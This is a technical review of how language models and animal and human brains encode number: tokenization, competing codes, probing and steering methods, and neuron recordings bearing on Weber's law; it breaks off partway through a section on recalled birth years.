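# How neural networks represent quantity, and what research on animal and human number sense implies for probing and editing it

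## Numbers, codes and the tools for reading them

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside trained neural networks, and number is a recurring subject. A network that answers questions about prices, dates or the count of apples in a photograph carries some information about quantity in its internal activity. Researchers broadly agree on this but disagree about the form that information takes. Numbers might lie along an evenly spaced line, along a line where larger numbers are closer together, on a set of cycles that follow the decimal digits, or across a population of units that each respond most to one number. The form matters to anyone who wants to read a number out of a network, or to change one and have the output change to match. Psychologists and neuroscientists have asked the same question about people and animals for much longer, and several methods now used on language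 models come from them.

The networks in this report are stacks of layers, each of which turns one list of values into another. A hidden state is the list that a network computes at one layer for one piece of text or one patch of an image. In Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta, each hidden state has 4,096 entries. Asking how a network represents number means asking how its hidden states for different numbers relate to one another.

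### Numerosity, numeral and magnitude

Numerosity is the number of items in a set, such as seven dots on a card. A numeral is a written symbol for a number, such as "7". Magnitude is how large a number is, whatever its notation, so "570", "five hundred and seventy" and "5.7 × 10^2" are different numerals with the same magnitude.

A model that handles numerals well may not grasp their magnitude. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (Yuchi, Du and Eisner, 2026) tested open models of seven to eight billion parameters on questions such as whether 5.7 × 10^2 or 580 is larger. The models made no errors when both numbers were in the same notation, but when the notations differed they answered only 50 to 70 per cent correctly, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

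Each kind of stimulus also has its own confounds. More dots usually cover more area or are packed more densely, and numerals for larger numbers usually have more digits. A signal that grows with number may therefore reflect area, density or digit count instead.

### How a language model receives a number

A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary, and the network starts from a learned list of values for each token, called an embedding. Levy and Geva (2024) point out in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* that Llama 3 has one token for each integer from 0 to 999, while Mistral 7B has one token per digit. "375" is therefore one token in Llama 3 and three in Mistral. Mistral needs several layers to combine the digits, so Levy and Geva use the hidden state at the last digit.

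Developers have tried many other schemes. According to Singh and Strouse's *Tokenization counts* (2024), GPT-3's tokenizer built its vocabulary from frequent strings, so 710 might have its own token while 711 did not. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 split long numbers into groups of three digits from the left, so 8302080 becomes 830, 208 and 0. When Singh and Strouse added commas to force grouping from the right, GPT-3.5's accuracy on additions of seven to nine digits rose from 75.6 to 97.8 per cent. The tokenizer in the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) groups digits from the right (1, 234, 567), so each three-digit token keeps a fixed place value. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 gives each digit its own token. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) infers from token counts that Anthropic's Claude models use groups of three.

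Tokenization also determines how much of an answer the network produces at once. For 347 + 231, Llama 3 must produce 578 in one step, whereas a model with digit tokens produces 5, then 7, then 8. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, trained small networks on such sums and varied the input and output tokens independently. They wrote numbers with the units digit first, so that any carry came from a digit already produced. At the equals sign, they could recover all three digits of the answer by the last layer if the output was a single token, but only the first output digit if the network produced the answer digit by digit. The input format made little difference.

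So two networks can hold different information at the same point in the same sum simply because their tokenizers differ. Researchers rarely account for this. Baeumel and colleagues surveyed 120 recent papers on numerical reasoning and found that 11 mentioned how the models tokenized numbers, while 83 compared models across the two tokenization regimes without comment.

### Four candidate codes

In a **linear code**, the hidden state for a number n is a fixed starting point plus n times some direction v, so the distance between the states for a and b is proportional to |a − b|.

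A **log-compressed code** represents n as log n. The distance between the codes for a and b is then proportional to |log a − log b|, so pairs with the same ratio are equally far apart, and consecutive numbers get closer together as they get larger.

A **digit-wise code** represents the units, tens and hundreds digits separately. In Levy and Geva's version, each digit t sits on its own circle at the point (cos 2πt/10, sin 2πt/10), so 9 is next to 0. A periodic feature is closely related. It is a component of the hidden state that repeats as the number grows. Fu, Zhou and colleagues report in *Convergent Evolution* (2026) that many kinds of language model have features with periods 2, 5 and 10. A feature with period 2 separates odd from even numbers, and one with period 10 follows the units digit.

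In a **place code**, each unit responds most to one preferred number and less to numbers further away, and is usually modelled as a bell curve centred on the preferred number. Neuroscientists contrast this with a **summation code**, in which each unit's activity only rises or only falls as number grows. Chen and Verguts (2013), in *Spontaneous summation or numerosity-selective coding?*, note that a summation code suits judging which of two numbers is larger, and a place code suits judging whether they are the same. If every unit in a summation code follows log n, as in their simulation, the population traces a log-compressed line.

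To show how far the codes differ, the table gives the distance between each pair of the numbers 8, 9, 80 and 90 under each code. The scales of the columns are arbitrary, so distances can be compared only within a column. The digit column treats 8 and 9 as 08 and 09. The last column assumes many tuned units spaced evenly along a logarithmic axis, each with a bell-shaped tuning curve whose standard deviation is 0.25 in natural logs. Each population response is scaled to length 1.

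| Pair | Linear | Log-compressed (base 10) | Digit-wise (circles) | Place code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 9 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| 80 and 90 | 10 | 0.05 | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| 9 and 90 | 81 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.41 |
| 9 and 80 | 71 | 0.95 | 1.33 | 1.41 |
| 8 and 90 | 82 | 1.05 | 1.33 | 1.41 |
| 8 and 80 | 72 | 1.00 | 1.66 | 1.41 |

Every code puts 8 and 9 close together, so that pair can't distinguish the codes. The linear code puts 80 and 90 ten times as far apart as 8 and 9, while the log-compressed and digit-wise codes put both pairs the same distance apart. Those two codes differ on pairs in which one number is ten times the other. The log-compressed code puts 9 and 90 as far apart as 8 and 80, but the digit-wise code puts them about half as far apart, because 9 is next to 0 on the circle and 8 is two steps away. A lone feature of period 10 would put 80 and 90 on the same point.

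The place code differs in that the distance between two numbers stops growing once they share no responsive units. These distances also depend on the width of the bell curves. With a fixed standard deviation of 2 on an ordinary number axis, 8 and 9 would stay close (0.35), while 80 and 90 would already be at the maximum distance.

A hidden state with thousands of entries can hold several of the four codes at once, along with patterns that none of them describes. Cacioli (2026), in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, compared plain logarithmic distance with a version that adds a fixed amount whenever two numbers have different digit counts. This addition, which increases the predicted distance between 9 and 80 but not between 80 and 90, improved the fit in all six models at every layer chosen for the main test. Token count can't fully explain the effect, because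 it also appeared in Llama 3, where 9 and 10 are one token each. Researchers still disagree about which code dominates in language models.

### Two ambiguous terms

"Linear" can mean that numbers are evenly spaced, or only that a linear probe can read the quantity by taking a weighted sum of the entries of a hidden state. If hidden states follow a log-compressed code exactly, a weighted sum along the direction v returns log n without error, even though the numbers are not evenly spaced. Yuchi and colleagues trained linear probes on the base-2 logarithm of the number and explained over 99.8 per cent of its variance in Mistral 7B on synthetic text. They described log-magnitude as "encoded linearly", which is true in the second sense but is not evidence that the numbers are evenly spaced.

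A probe can recover n even if the code does not space numbers evenly. In an extreme place code, for example, each number has one unit that responds only to it. A weighted sum of these units can return n, log n or whether n is odd, because each unit's weight can be set to the desired answer for its number. A logarithmic curve is also nearly straight over a short range, with its slope falling by only a ninth between 80 and 90. From here on, "linear code" means a code that spaces numbers evenly.

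"Place-coded" is similarly ambiguous. It can refer to place value, the convention by which the 9 in 90 stands for nine tens, or to tuned units, where the number depends on which units in a population are active. Only the second is a place code, since place value belongs to the digit-wise code.

### Probes, maps and interventions

Training a probe means choosing weights that predict a quantity from a network's hidden states while the network stays fixed. Levy and Geva's circular probe predicts a digit's two coordinates on a circle, then converts the angle back into a digit. If a probe succeeds on numbers absent from its training set, the hidden states contain the information in a form the probe can extract. A good fit to the training numbers may show nothing, because a probe with far more weights than training numbers can fit almost any data. Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer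 Magnitude Representations*, fitted a probe with 4,096 weights to 26 numbers and got a perfect fit at every layer.

A flexible probe can also compute the answer itself from other information in the hidden state, a possibility that Baeumel and colleagues raise about some of their own results. A probe's failure doesn't show that the information is absent, since a different probe might find it. And even when a probe can extract information, the model may not use it to produce its output, as Yuchi and colleagues point out.

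Principal component analysis (PCA) needs no target quantity. It finds the direction along which a set of hidden states varies most, then the next most variable direction at right angles to it, and so on. A plot of the first two or three components often shows the broad shape on which numbers lie, such as a line, an arc or a ring. Because PCA isn't given the numbers, an ordering that appears on the first component is better evidence than a perfect fit from an oversized probe, and Cacioli used PCA to check for such an ordering. PCA misses anything that contributes little variance, however much the output depends on it, and the largest component may reflect digit count or word frequency.

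Representational similarity analysis (RSA) works on tables of distances like the one above. The researcher measures the distance between hidden states for every pair of numbers (26 numbers give 325 pairs), computes the distances that each theory predicts, and correlates the two, usually by rank. Pairs that share a number are not independent, so the significance test shuffles the numbers rather than the pairs. RSA can show that logarithmic spacing fits much better than even spacing, but it does not identify the format that produces the distances. Cacioli concedes that any smooth compression of magnitude would give similar correlations, and in the table the same two pairs are closest for both the log-compressed line and the tuned units.

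Unlike these methods, activation patching changes the network's computation. The researcher runs the network on "375 + 0 =", replaces part of a hidden state with the corresponding part from a run on "325 + 0 =", and sees whether the answer changes to 325. If it does, the output depends on something in the replaced part. If the answer doesn't change, the network may still use that information, from a second copy elsewhere or from an entry the patch didn't replace. Replacing the whole hidden state doesn't show which code carried the number, because it replaces every code at once.

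Steering moves a hidden state along a chosen direction or path instead of importing one from another run. Its effect depends on the code. If a push turns 8 into 9, the same push turns 80 into 81 under a linear code and 80 into 90 under a log-compressed code. On a digit circle, no fixed push adds one to every digit, because the push from 8 to 9 is the reverse of the push from 3 to 4. A place code requires turning some units down and others up, and which ones depends on the starting number.

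Levy and Geva moved the tens digit to the opposite side of its circle, which should turn 375 into 325. In Llama 3 8B, this produced exactly the intended output for 10 per cent of numbers, which is a hundred times the chance rate but far from reliable control. Steering shows that moving along a direction is enough to change the output, but it does not show that the network relies on that direction in ordinary use. A large enough push in any direction can disrupt a network, so careful researchers compare the effect of their chosen direction with that of equally large pushes in random directions.

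### Weber's law

The log-compressed code has a long history in the study of perception. Weber's law holds that the smallest noticeable difference from a quantity is a fixed fraction of that quantity, ΔI/I = c, where c is the Weber fraction. An observer with a Weber fraction of 0.20 can just tell 12 dots from 10, 60 from 50, and 120 from 100.

Two regularities follow, and *Absolute Numerosity Discrimination as a Case Study in Comparative Vertebrate Intelligence* (Nieder, 2020) describes both in people, monkeys and crows. The distance effect is that numbers are easier to tell apart the further apart they are, so 8 against 12 is easier than 8 against 9. The size effect is that a fixed difference is harder to detect between larger numbers, so 80 against 81 is harder than 8 against 9. Difficulty depends on the ratio, so 80 against 90 should be about as hard as 8 against 9. The law is an approximation,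 and *Do estimates of numerosity really adhere to Weber's law?* (Testolin and McClelland, 2020) reexamines two data sets that others had cited as prototypical support for it.

Weber's law in behaviour is consistent with either a logarithmic or an evenly spaced mental scale. Fechner's law, derived from Weber's, assumes the logarithmic one, with sensation proportional to log I. On a logarithmic scale with constant noise, 10 and 12 are as far apart as 100 and 120, and so equally easy to confuse. An evenly spaced scale gives the same result if the noise grows in proportion to the number, because the gap between 100 and 120 is ten times wider but the noise is ten times larger too. Roitman, Brannon and Platt (2007), in *Monotonic Coding of Numerosity in Macaque Lateral Intraparietal Area*, list both as candidates for the mental number line. *The Approximate Number System Acuity Redefined* reports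 that the two make similar predictions for accuracy, and that the evenly spaced version fails to fit only when response times are also considered. A language model whose errors follow Weber's law could likewise have either scale, but its hidden states can be measured directly, unlike an observer's mental scale.

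## How brains encode the number of things

Because behaviour doesn't settle which scale the mind uses for number, neuroscientists have looked for it in the firing of single neurons. They have found some neurons tuned to a particular number, as in a place code, and others whose firing only rises or only falls as number increases, as in a summation code. Researchers have argued for about twenty years over which kind encodes number and on what scale, and much of the argument is about how they select the neurons they report.

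### Neurons with a preferred number

Most of the evidence for tuned neurons comes from Andreas Nieder and colleagues, who have used much the same task throughout. A monkey sees a display of dots, remembers it for a second and then sees another. If the two have the same number of dots, the monkey releases a lever. The dots change position and size from trial to trial, and control displays hold total area or density constant, so the monkey can't reliably use area or density to answer.

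In *Coding of Cognitive Magnitude*, Nieder and Miller (2003) recorded from 352 neurons in the prefrontal cortex of two monkeys that saw one to five dots. While the dots were on the screen, 131 of the neurons were selective for number. Each of these fired most for one number, called its preferred number, and its firing fell off gradually on either side.

When only the numbers 1 to 5 are tested, a neuron that responds most to 1 or 5 may not be tuned to that number, because its response may simply fall or rise as number increases. Nieder and Merten (2007), in *A Labeled-Line Code for Small and Large Numerosities*, therefore tested numbers up to 30. Of 519 prefrontal neurons, 29 per cent were selective for number while the dots were visible, and their preferred numbers ranged from 1 to 30. When a monkey answered wrongly, the neurons fired to their preferred number at only about 70 per cent of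 the rate on correct trials. This links the neurons to the monkey's judgement but doesn't show that the judgement depends on them. *Pharmacological inactivation does not support a unique causal role for intraparietal sulcus* (2017) reports that inactivating parietal cortex with drugs gave no support for a unique causal role there.

Crows have such neurons too. Nieder, comparing species, reports that they lie in the nidopallium caudolaterale, a region often likened to the mammalian prefrontal cortex, although the two evolved separately. On displays of 4 to 30 dots, macaques and people who had no time to count both had an average Weber fraction of 0.55. The crows' average was 1.42, perhaps partly because their version of the task required less precision.

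The evidence in people comes from epilepsy patients whose doctors had implanted electrodes. Kutter, Bostroem and colleagues (2018), in *Single Neurons in the Human Brain Encode Numbers*, recorded from 585 neurons in the medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus, while nine patients did sums with the numbers 1 to 5, shown sometimes as dots and sometimes as numerals. About 16 per cent of the neurons were selective for the number of dots and 3 per cent for the numeral, but only six neurons were selective for both. A classifier using the dot-selective neurons identified the number 66 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing, and its mistakes were mostly neighbouring numbers. Accuracy was 39 per cent with the numeral-selective neurons, and the mistakes showed hardly any such pattern. A finding about dots therefore may not apply to numerals, which are what language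 models mostly receive.

Researchers have also recorded human neurons that signal an empty set or the numeral 0 (Kutter, Dehnen and colleagues, 2024, *Single-neuron representation of nonsymbolic and symbolic number zero*). Recordings in macaques showed neurons tuned to the number of hand movements the animal was about to make (Seidler, Westendorff and Nieder, 2026, *Sensorimotor transformation of number in the primate parietal cortex*).

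### Neurons that rise or fall with number

In *Monotonic Coding of Numerosity in Macaque Lateral Intraparietal Area*, Roitman, Brannon and Platt looked for summation neurons in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), a part of parietal cortex where each neuron responds to one region of the visual field. The monkeys only had to look towards a target and did not need to judge number. Meanwhile, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 dots appeared in the neuron's region, on the other side of the screen from the target. The number of dots signalled the size of the coming reward. The researchers changed which number went with the smaller reward from block to block so that they could separate the effect of number from that of reward.

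Of the 57 neurons studied, 14 fired more as the number rose and 17 fired less. A test that assumes no particular response shape identified 35 neurons as sensitive to number, and 30 of these responded most to the smallest or the largest number shown.

The two kinds of neuron may be two stages of one process, as they are in several computer models. In such a model, one unit might become active at three or more items and another at four or more. A third unit that the first excites and the second inhibits will then respond almost only to three items. Roitman and colleagues suggest that LIP neurons may provide this kind of input to the tuned neurons found elsewhere.

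Recordings from pigeons fit that order. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Categorical Representation of Numerosity in the Pigeon Entopallium*, trained two pigeons to match displays of one to five dots. They recorded from the entopallium, a visual region whose output reaches the area where crows have tuned neurons. Of 467 neurons, 191 were selective for number. As the number of dots increased, 155 of these generally fired more and the other 36 fired less. Wu and colleagues call the responses "quasi-monotonic" because some changed in steps. One neuron, for example, separated 1 and 2 from 3, 4 and 5 but barely distinguished the numbers within each group. The neurons that fired more for larger numbers began to distinguish numbers about 190 milliseconds after the dots appeared, and those that fired less began at about 390 milliseconds.

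The range of one to five is a weakness, because a neuron that prefers eight items would also fire more and more from one to five. *Topographic numerosity maps cover subitizing and estimation ranges* (Cai, Hofstetter and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar case at one site in brain scans. The site's response kept rising as people viewed one to seven dots, but it peaked at 16 when the range extended to 64. Some of the pigeons' rising neurons could likewise be tuned to a number above five. The LIP recordings are less open to this doubt because they go up to 32.

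Nieder (2017), in *Magnitude Codes for Cross-Modal Working Memory in the Primate Frontal Association Cortex*, suggests instead that the task shapes the code. When monkeys judge which of two vibrations is faster, the firing rates of frontal neurons rise or fall with frequency. When monkeys match an exact number, each neuron is tuned, firing most for a particular number. Nieder acknowledged that nobody had tested monkeys on both tasks with the same magnitudes. The pigeons did a matching task and still had neurons whose firing rose or fell with number, so the task can't be the whole explanation unless many of those neurons are tuned to numbers above five.

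### How summation neurons can look tuned

Viswanathan and Nieder recorded neurons in a parietal area and the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that had never learned a number task. For each number from 1 to 5, they found neurons that responded most to that number, though most of these neurons preferred 1 or 5. Chen and Verguts objected to the step in this study that assigned each neuron a preferred number.

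Chen and Verguts simulated only summation neurons. Rising neurons responded to n items with 9.01 log n + 40.20, and falling neurons with 54.6 − 5.34 log n. The constants came from fits to the LIP recordings. They simulated 50 rising and 50 falling neurons each for the parietal area and prefrontal cortex, adding random noise to each response with a standard deviation of 4 for the parietal area and 2 for prefrontal cortex. Following the published procedure, they took the number with the highest response as each neuron's preferred number, grouped the neurons by preference and averaged the responses in each group. The averages looked like tuning curves, including those for the groups that preferred 2, 3 and 4.

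The effect comes from how the neurons are selected. With a natural logarithm, a rising neuron responds to 5 only 2.0 units more strongly than to 4. If the noise on each response has a standard deviation of 4 units, the response to 4 comes out higher 36 per cent of the time. Such neurons can end up in the group that prefers 4, and averaging doesn't remove the error, because the group contains only neurons whose response to 4 happened to be the highest. Chen and Verguts add that in their simulation, as in the parietal recordings, more neurons preferred 4 than 3, and more preferred 3 than 2.

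Nieder and Merten had already answered an earlier form of this objection, that neurons preferring the lowest or highest number are really summation neurons. They split the trials into two halves and determined each neuron's preferred number separately in each half. The two sets of preferences correlated at 0.80. Kutter and colleagues did the same with human neurons and found a correlation of 0.83.

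These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Under Chen and Verguts's equations, with the parietal noise level in each half of the trials, purely monotonic neurons would give a correlation of about 0.7, and a higher one with less noise. This is because neurons whose responses rise with number would mostly appear to prefer 4 or 5 in both halves, and those whose responses fall would mostly appear to prefer 1 or 2. A stricter test would take the neurons that prefer 3 in one half and check whether their average response peaks at 3 in the other. Kutter and colleagues' result is especially open to this objection, since they tested only 1 to 5 and more of their dot-selective neurons preferred 5 than any other number.

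Noise is a less plausible explanation for the results of Nieder and Merten's experiment, which used a wider range of numbers. With Chen and Verguts's constants, a neuron whose response rises with number responds about 14.5 units more strongly to 30 than to 6. That difference is more than three times the larger noise level, so noise would seldom make the neuron appear to prefer 6. The recorded neurons that preferred 1 or 30 were also more sharply tuned than average, whereas a population of summation neurons should include many with shallow slopes.

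Perception experiments provide evidence that doesn't depend on selecting neurons. In *Visual adaptation reveals multichannel coding for numerosity* (2023), people who had adapted to displays of 50 dots generally underestimated smaller numbers and overestimated larger ones. This would happen if adaptation weakened channels tuned to numbers near 50, because the remaining activity would shift away from 50 on both sides. A pair of opposed channels, one whose activity rises with number and one whose activity falls, would shift all judgements in the same direction. However, the effect extended from 10 to 250 dots, so the channels would have to be very wide, and it is unclear how they relate to single neurons.

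The evidence for tuned neurons is therefore strong in monkeys trained to match numbers over a wide range, but weaker in animals without such training. In 2017 Nieder cited the untrained monkeys as proof that training does not create the tuned code, but did not discuss the simulation. The same doubt applies wherever researchers select units by their highest response, including number-selective units in artificial networks.

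### Two scales that predict the same behaviour

Either kind of neuron could follow a logarithmic scale or an evenly spaced one. Dehaene (2003), in *The neural basis of the Weber–Fechner law*, argues for a logarithmic scale with constant noise. Gallistel and Gelman argue for an evenly spaced scale with noise that grows in proportion to the number, which Lorenzi, Perrino and Vallortigara (2021), in *Numerosities and Other Magnitudes in the Brains*, call the scalar variability proposal.

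Each side also argues that its scale is useful. According to Dehaene, Gallistel prefers even spacing because it makes sums and differences easy to calculate. On a logarithmic scale, adding the positions of two numbers gives the position of their product instead of their sum. Dehaene and Changeux replied that a logarithmic scale can cover a large range without a huge increase in the number of neurons, which is a kind of efficient-coding argument.

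To compare the predictions, suppose an observer sees displays of n and m dots, with m the larger, and picks the one with the higher internal value. On the logarithmic account, the two values vary around ln n and ln m, each with standard deviation σ. Their difference has mean ln(m/n) and standard deviation σ√2, so the discriminability (the mean difference in units of its standard deviation) is

d = ln(m/n) / (σ√2).

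On the evenly spaced account, the values vary around n and m with standard deviations σn and σm, so

d = (m − n) / (σ√(n² + m²)).

If we divide the numerator and denominator by n and write r for the ratio m/n, this becomes (r − 1) / (σ√(1 + r²)). In both accounts, then, discriminability depends only on the ratio, as Weber's law requires. With normally distributed noise, the probability of a correct choice is the area under the standard normal curve to the left of d. The table uses σ = 0.2.

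| Pair | Logarithmic scale, constant noise | Even scale, proportional noise |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 12 | 0.645 (74.0% correct) | 0.640 (73.9% correct) |
| 20 and 24 | 0.645 (74.0% correct) | 0.640 (73.9% correct) |
| 10 and 15 | 1.43 (92.4% correct) | 1.39 (91.7% correct) |
| 10 and 20 | 2.45 (99.3% correct) | 2.24 (98.7% correct) |

At this noise level, the two predictions differ by at most 0.8 percentage points at any ratio. The difference an experiment could detect is even smaller, because a researcher who fits the two accounts to data can choose a slightly different σ for each. The predictions agree closely because, if r = 1 + ε, the two formulas have the same ε and ε² terms and differ only from ε³ onwards.

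The shape of an animal's errors is not much more help in telling a compressed scale from an evenly spaced one. Nieder and Miller plotted how often their monkeys judged a second display to match the first. The curves fell more gently towards larger numbers on an ordinary number axis but were symmetrical on a logarithmic one, which they took as support for a compressed scale. But if both displays produce noisy internal values, the evenly spaced account also makes 5 and 20 equally easy to tell from 10, because its formula gives the same d for r and 1/r apart from the sign. An observer with an evenly spaced scale could therefore also produce curves that are symmetrical on a logarithmic axis.

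### What the tuning curves add

Nieder and Miller also examined the neurons. They reasoned that if the scale is logarithmic, tuning curves should be symmetrical bells on a logarithmic axis, with the same width for every preferred number. If the scale is evenly spaced and noise grows in proportion to the number, the curves should be symmetrical on an ordinary axis and widen as the preferred number grows. They fitted bell curves to the data on four axes: ordinary, logarithmic and two in between (n to the power 0.5 and n to the power 0.33). While the dots were on screen, the average fit (r²) was 0.72 on the ordinary axis, 0.86 on the 0.33-power axis and 0.89 on the logarithmic axis.

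The gaps in fit are small because a skewed bell curve is still fairly close to a symmetrical one, but the fit was consistently better on all three compressed axes than on the ordinary one. Dehaene concluded that the mental number line is logarithmic rather than linear, but conceded that a power function fitted almost as well. He suggested testing a wider range of numbers to distinguish the two functions.

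Nieder and Merten later tested that wider range. The neurons' tuning curves widened in proportion to the preferred number on a linear axis but kept a constant width on a logarithmic one. The compressed axes again fitted the data better than the linear axis, but did not differ significantly from one another. The experiment therefore supports a compressed scale but doesn't show that it is exactly logarithmic.

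The evidence from summation neurons is more mixed. In the rising LIP neurons, firing rate had an average correlation of 0.86 with the number itself and 0.82 with its logarithm, and Roitman and colleagues found no significant difference in fit. The falling neurons fitted the logarithm slightly better. In the pigeons, a straight line against the logarithm explained 88 per cent of the variation in the average rising neuron, compared with 84 per cent against the number itself. For falling neurons, the figures were 93 and 87 per cent. Here too, the number raised to the power of 0.33 fitted almost as well as the logarithm.

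Even clearly logarithmic tuning curves would not settle Gallistel's point about arithmetic, because a weighted sum of the tuned neurons' responses can equal n itself. Later stages of the brain could therefore still add and subtract on an evenly spaced scale. The recordings show only how the measured neurons respond, which is part of what the two sides disagree about.

### Whether small numbers are separate

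When people see up to about four items, they can say how many there are quickly and almost without error. Psychologists call this ability subitizing. For more items, people need to count or estimate. Some researchers infer that a separate system handles small numbers. Others, as Lorenzi and colleagues note, think one system is enough, because its noise is so low for small numbers that its estimates look exact.

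That explanation is hard to defend if the noise is constant on a logarithmic scale. With σ = 0.2, an observer who names the nearest whole number would be right about three dots only about 60 per cent of the time. Being right about four dots 99 per cent of the time would require a σ of about 0.05, which would also let the observer tell 10 dots from 12 more than 99 per cent of the time. Without counting, people do much worse than that. Either the brain has a separate mechanism for small numbers, or a single system handles all numbers but is disproportionately precise for small ones.

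Recordings from single human neurons point to a boundary near four. In a 2023 study by Kutter, Mormann, Nieder and colleagues, *Distinct neuronal representation of small and large numbers in the human medial temporal lobe* (announced by University Hospital Bonn, 2023), patients judged whether the number of dots on a screen was odd or even. They made almost no mistakes up to four dots, but beyond that their errors and thinking time increased with the number (Medical Xpress, 2023, *Nerve cells can detect small numbers of things*). The researchers report a matching change in the neurons.

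Cai and colleagues found no such break. They scanned eight people with a 7-tesla MRI scanner, which resolves finer detail than ordinary hospital machines. In six areas of the brain, the preferred number changed gradually along the cortical surface. The same maps appeared when the displays went up to 64 dots instead of 7, with preferences for larger numbers towards their far ends. Small numbers took up more of the surface, and tuning grew steadily wider as the preferred number increased. Cai and colleagues suggest that these two gradients explain why small numbers are easier to judge, without a second system.

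Monkey recordings also support continuity between small and large numbers. Nieder and Merten's monkeys had about the same Weber fraction for both, with no sign of a special system for the first few numbers. *Distinct Cerebral Pathways for Object Identity and Number in Human Infants* (2008) cites an experiment in which adults tapped a target number of times without counting. The number of taps varied even for small targets, and this variation was continuous with that for larger ones.

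Timing may reconcile some of these results. Fornaciai and Park (2017), in *Distinct Neural Signatures for Very Small and Very Large Numerosities*, recorded electrical activity from the scalps of people who saw either 1 to 4 or 100 to 400 dots. About 100 milliseconds after the dots appeared, the responses to the two ranges differed markedly. By 160 to 180 milliseconds, both ranges produced a similar signal that depended on number. The brain might therefore process the two ranges differently at first and then in a common stage. But people may judge texture instead of number when hundreds of dots are packed together, so the early difference doesn't necessarily mean that processing changes at four.

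The single-neuron study and the scans also differ in location and resolution. Kutter and colleagues recorded in the medial temporal lobe, while the maps lie in temporo-occipital, parieto-occipital, parietal and frontal cortex. Each site in a scan averages over roughly 250,000 neurons, which could smooth out an abrupt change in how sharply single neurons are tuned. A map's layout can also be continuous even if its precision changes abruptly. Single-neuron recordings in the mapped areas, using numbers below and above four, would directly test for such a change.

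## The case for a straight number line

Recordings from neurons favour a compressed scale for number, though not decisively. Many researchers who study language models began with a simpler idea, that a model represents the size of a number along a single direction in its hidden states. Three studies from 2024 set out the case for this idea. They mostly measured the order of numbers along that direction, but other researchers have cited them as evidence that models space numbers evenly.

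### Why one direction would be useful

A straight number line is a case of the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks represent features as directions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a weak form of the hypothesis, in which some features are approximately directions, from a strong form, in which nearly all are, and a number line requires only the weak form.

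*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) explains why it would be useful for a network to represent features as directions. A typical layer takes weighted sums of its inputs and then applies a simple non-linear step. If a feature lies along a direction, a neuron in the next layer can pick it out with one weighted sum, while other formats may take several layers to read. Yuchi and colleagues argue similarly that attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens, could extract magnitude through its linear projections.

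Suppose the hidden state for a number n is f(n) times a direction v, plus components that the reading weights ignore. One weighted sum then recovers f(n). A later layer can compare two numbers by subtracting one reading from the other and checking the sign. This works for any increasing f, so comparison doesn't require even spacing. Even spacing would make addition easier, though, which is also Gallistel's argument for an evenly spaced mental scale.

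In *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) argue that a model generalises only if its representations reflect the structure of its data, and that the natural structure of birth years or heights is a line.

### Reading numbers from sums

Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, tested Mistral 7B and the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. They wrote 1,000 addition questions for each number length from 2 to 10 digits, with both numbers in a question the same length. At each layer, they used ridge regression, which penalises large weights, to train a linear probe to predict the first number from the hidden state at its last digit. They did the same for the second number and for the model's answer, and kept a tenth of the questions for testing.

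In all of Zhu and colleagues' experiments, these probes predict log₂ x. They took logarithms for numerical stability, because the numbers ranged from tens to billions, and they report no competing probe for x itself. "Linearly" in their title means that a linear probe can read the value. Later papers disagree about whether the probes predicted the number or its logarithm. Cacioli describes the study as finding that a linear target fitted better than a logarithmic one. AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Number Representations in LLMs*, cite it for the assumption of even spacing but also see signs of compression in its results.

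The correlations were high at every layer, but the data set makes a high correlation easy to get. If the numbers are spread evenly within each length, digit count alone explains about 99 per cent of the variance in log₂ x. The first layer's predictions did fall into horizontal bands, one for each length. But Zhu and colleagues also trained control probes to predict a random number with the same digit count as the real one, and these had consistently larger errors, so the original probes detected more than length.

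The fit is also evidence that an evenly spaced line isn't the only code. A linear probe reading only such a line could return just n or a rescaled version of it, and n explains only about 30 per cent of the variance in log₂ n across these data. Yet by layer 10 of the smaller Llama model, the predictions were close to the true values. This doesn't establish that the model has a single logarithmic direction, because a probe can combine several features, including digit count, to predict log n.

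The probes could not recover exact values. At every layer, fewer than half of their readings were within 1 per cent of the true number. The correlation could still be high because the logarithms span about 30 units, and a 1 per cent error is only 0.014 of a unit. A probe could explain 99.9 per cent of the variance and still typically be wrong by about 20 per cent. Zhu and colleagues suggested that the models might encode numbers non-linearly or imprecisely. A small neural network probe did no better than the linear one, which they took as evidence that the code is linear or nearly so.

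They then tested whether Mistral 7B uses the direction when it adds four-digit numbers. They pushed the hidden states a fixed distance along the direction of the probe for the model's answer, over six consecutive layers, and counted a trial as a success if the answer increased. Layers 14 to 19 worked best, with success in 73 per cent of trials, far more than with a control that only rescaled the hidden state. In one example, the answer to 2936 + 3519 changed from 6455 to 12515. Because any increase counted as a success, the success rate doesn't show how numbers are spaced along the direction.

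When Zhu and colleagues instead calculated the push that should change the probe's reading by a chosen amount, the model still gave its original answer. They suggest that the push moved the hidden state out of the region where the model's number code is valid, and that a rotation might work better.

Their activation patching raises another difficulty. A probe can read the running value 567 from the hidden state at the 7 in 5678. But when they replaced that state with one from a run on 9999, the model answered as if the number were 5698, with only the tens digit changed. At that position, the sum seems to depend on the digit and not on the running value that the probe reads.

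### Moving a birth year

Heinzerling and Inui studied numbers that a model has to recall. They chose six properties from the Wikidata database: birth year, death year, population, elevation, latitude and longitude. For each, they asked four models about 1,000 well-known people or places, with questions such as "In what year was Karl Popper born?" They recorded the hidden state at the last token of the name, about 30 per cent of the way through the layers. The target was the number the model gave, whether or not it was right.

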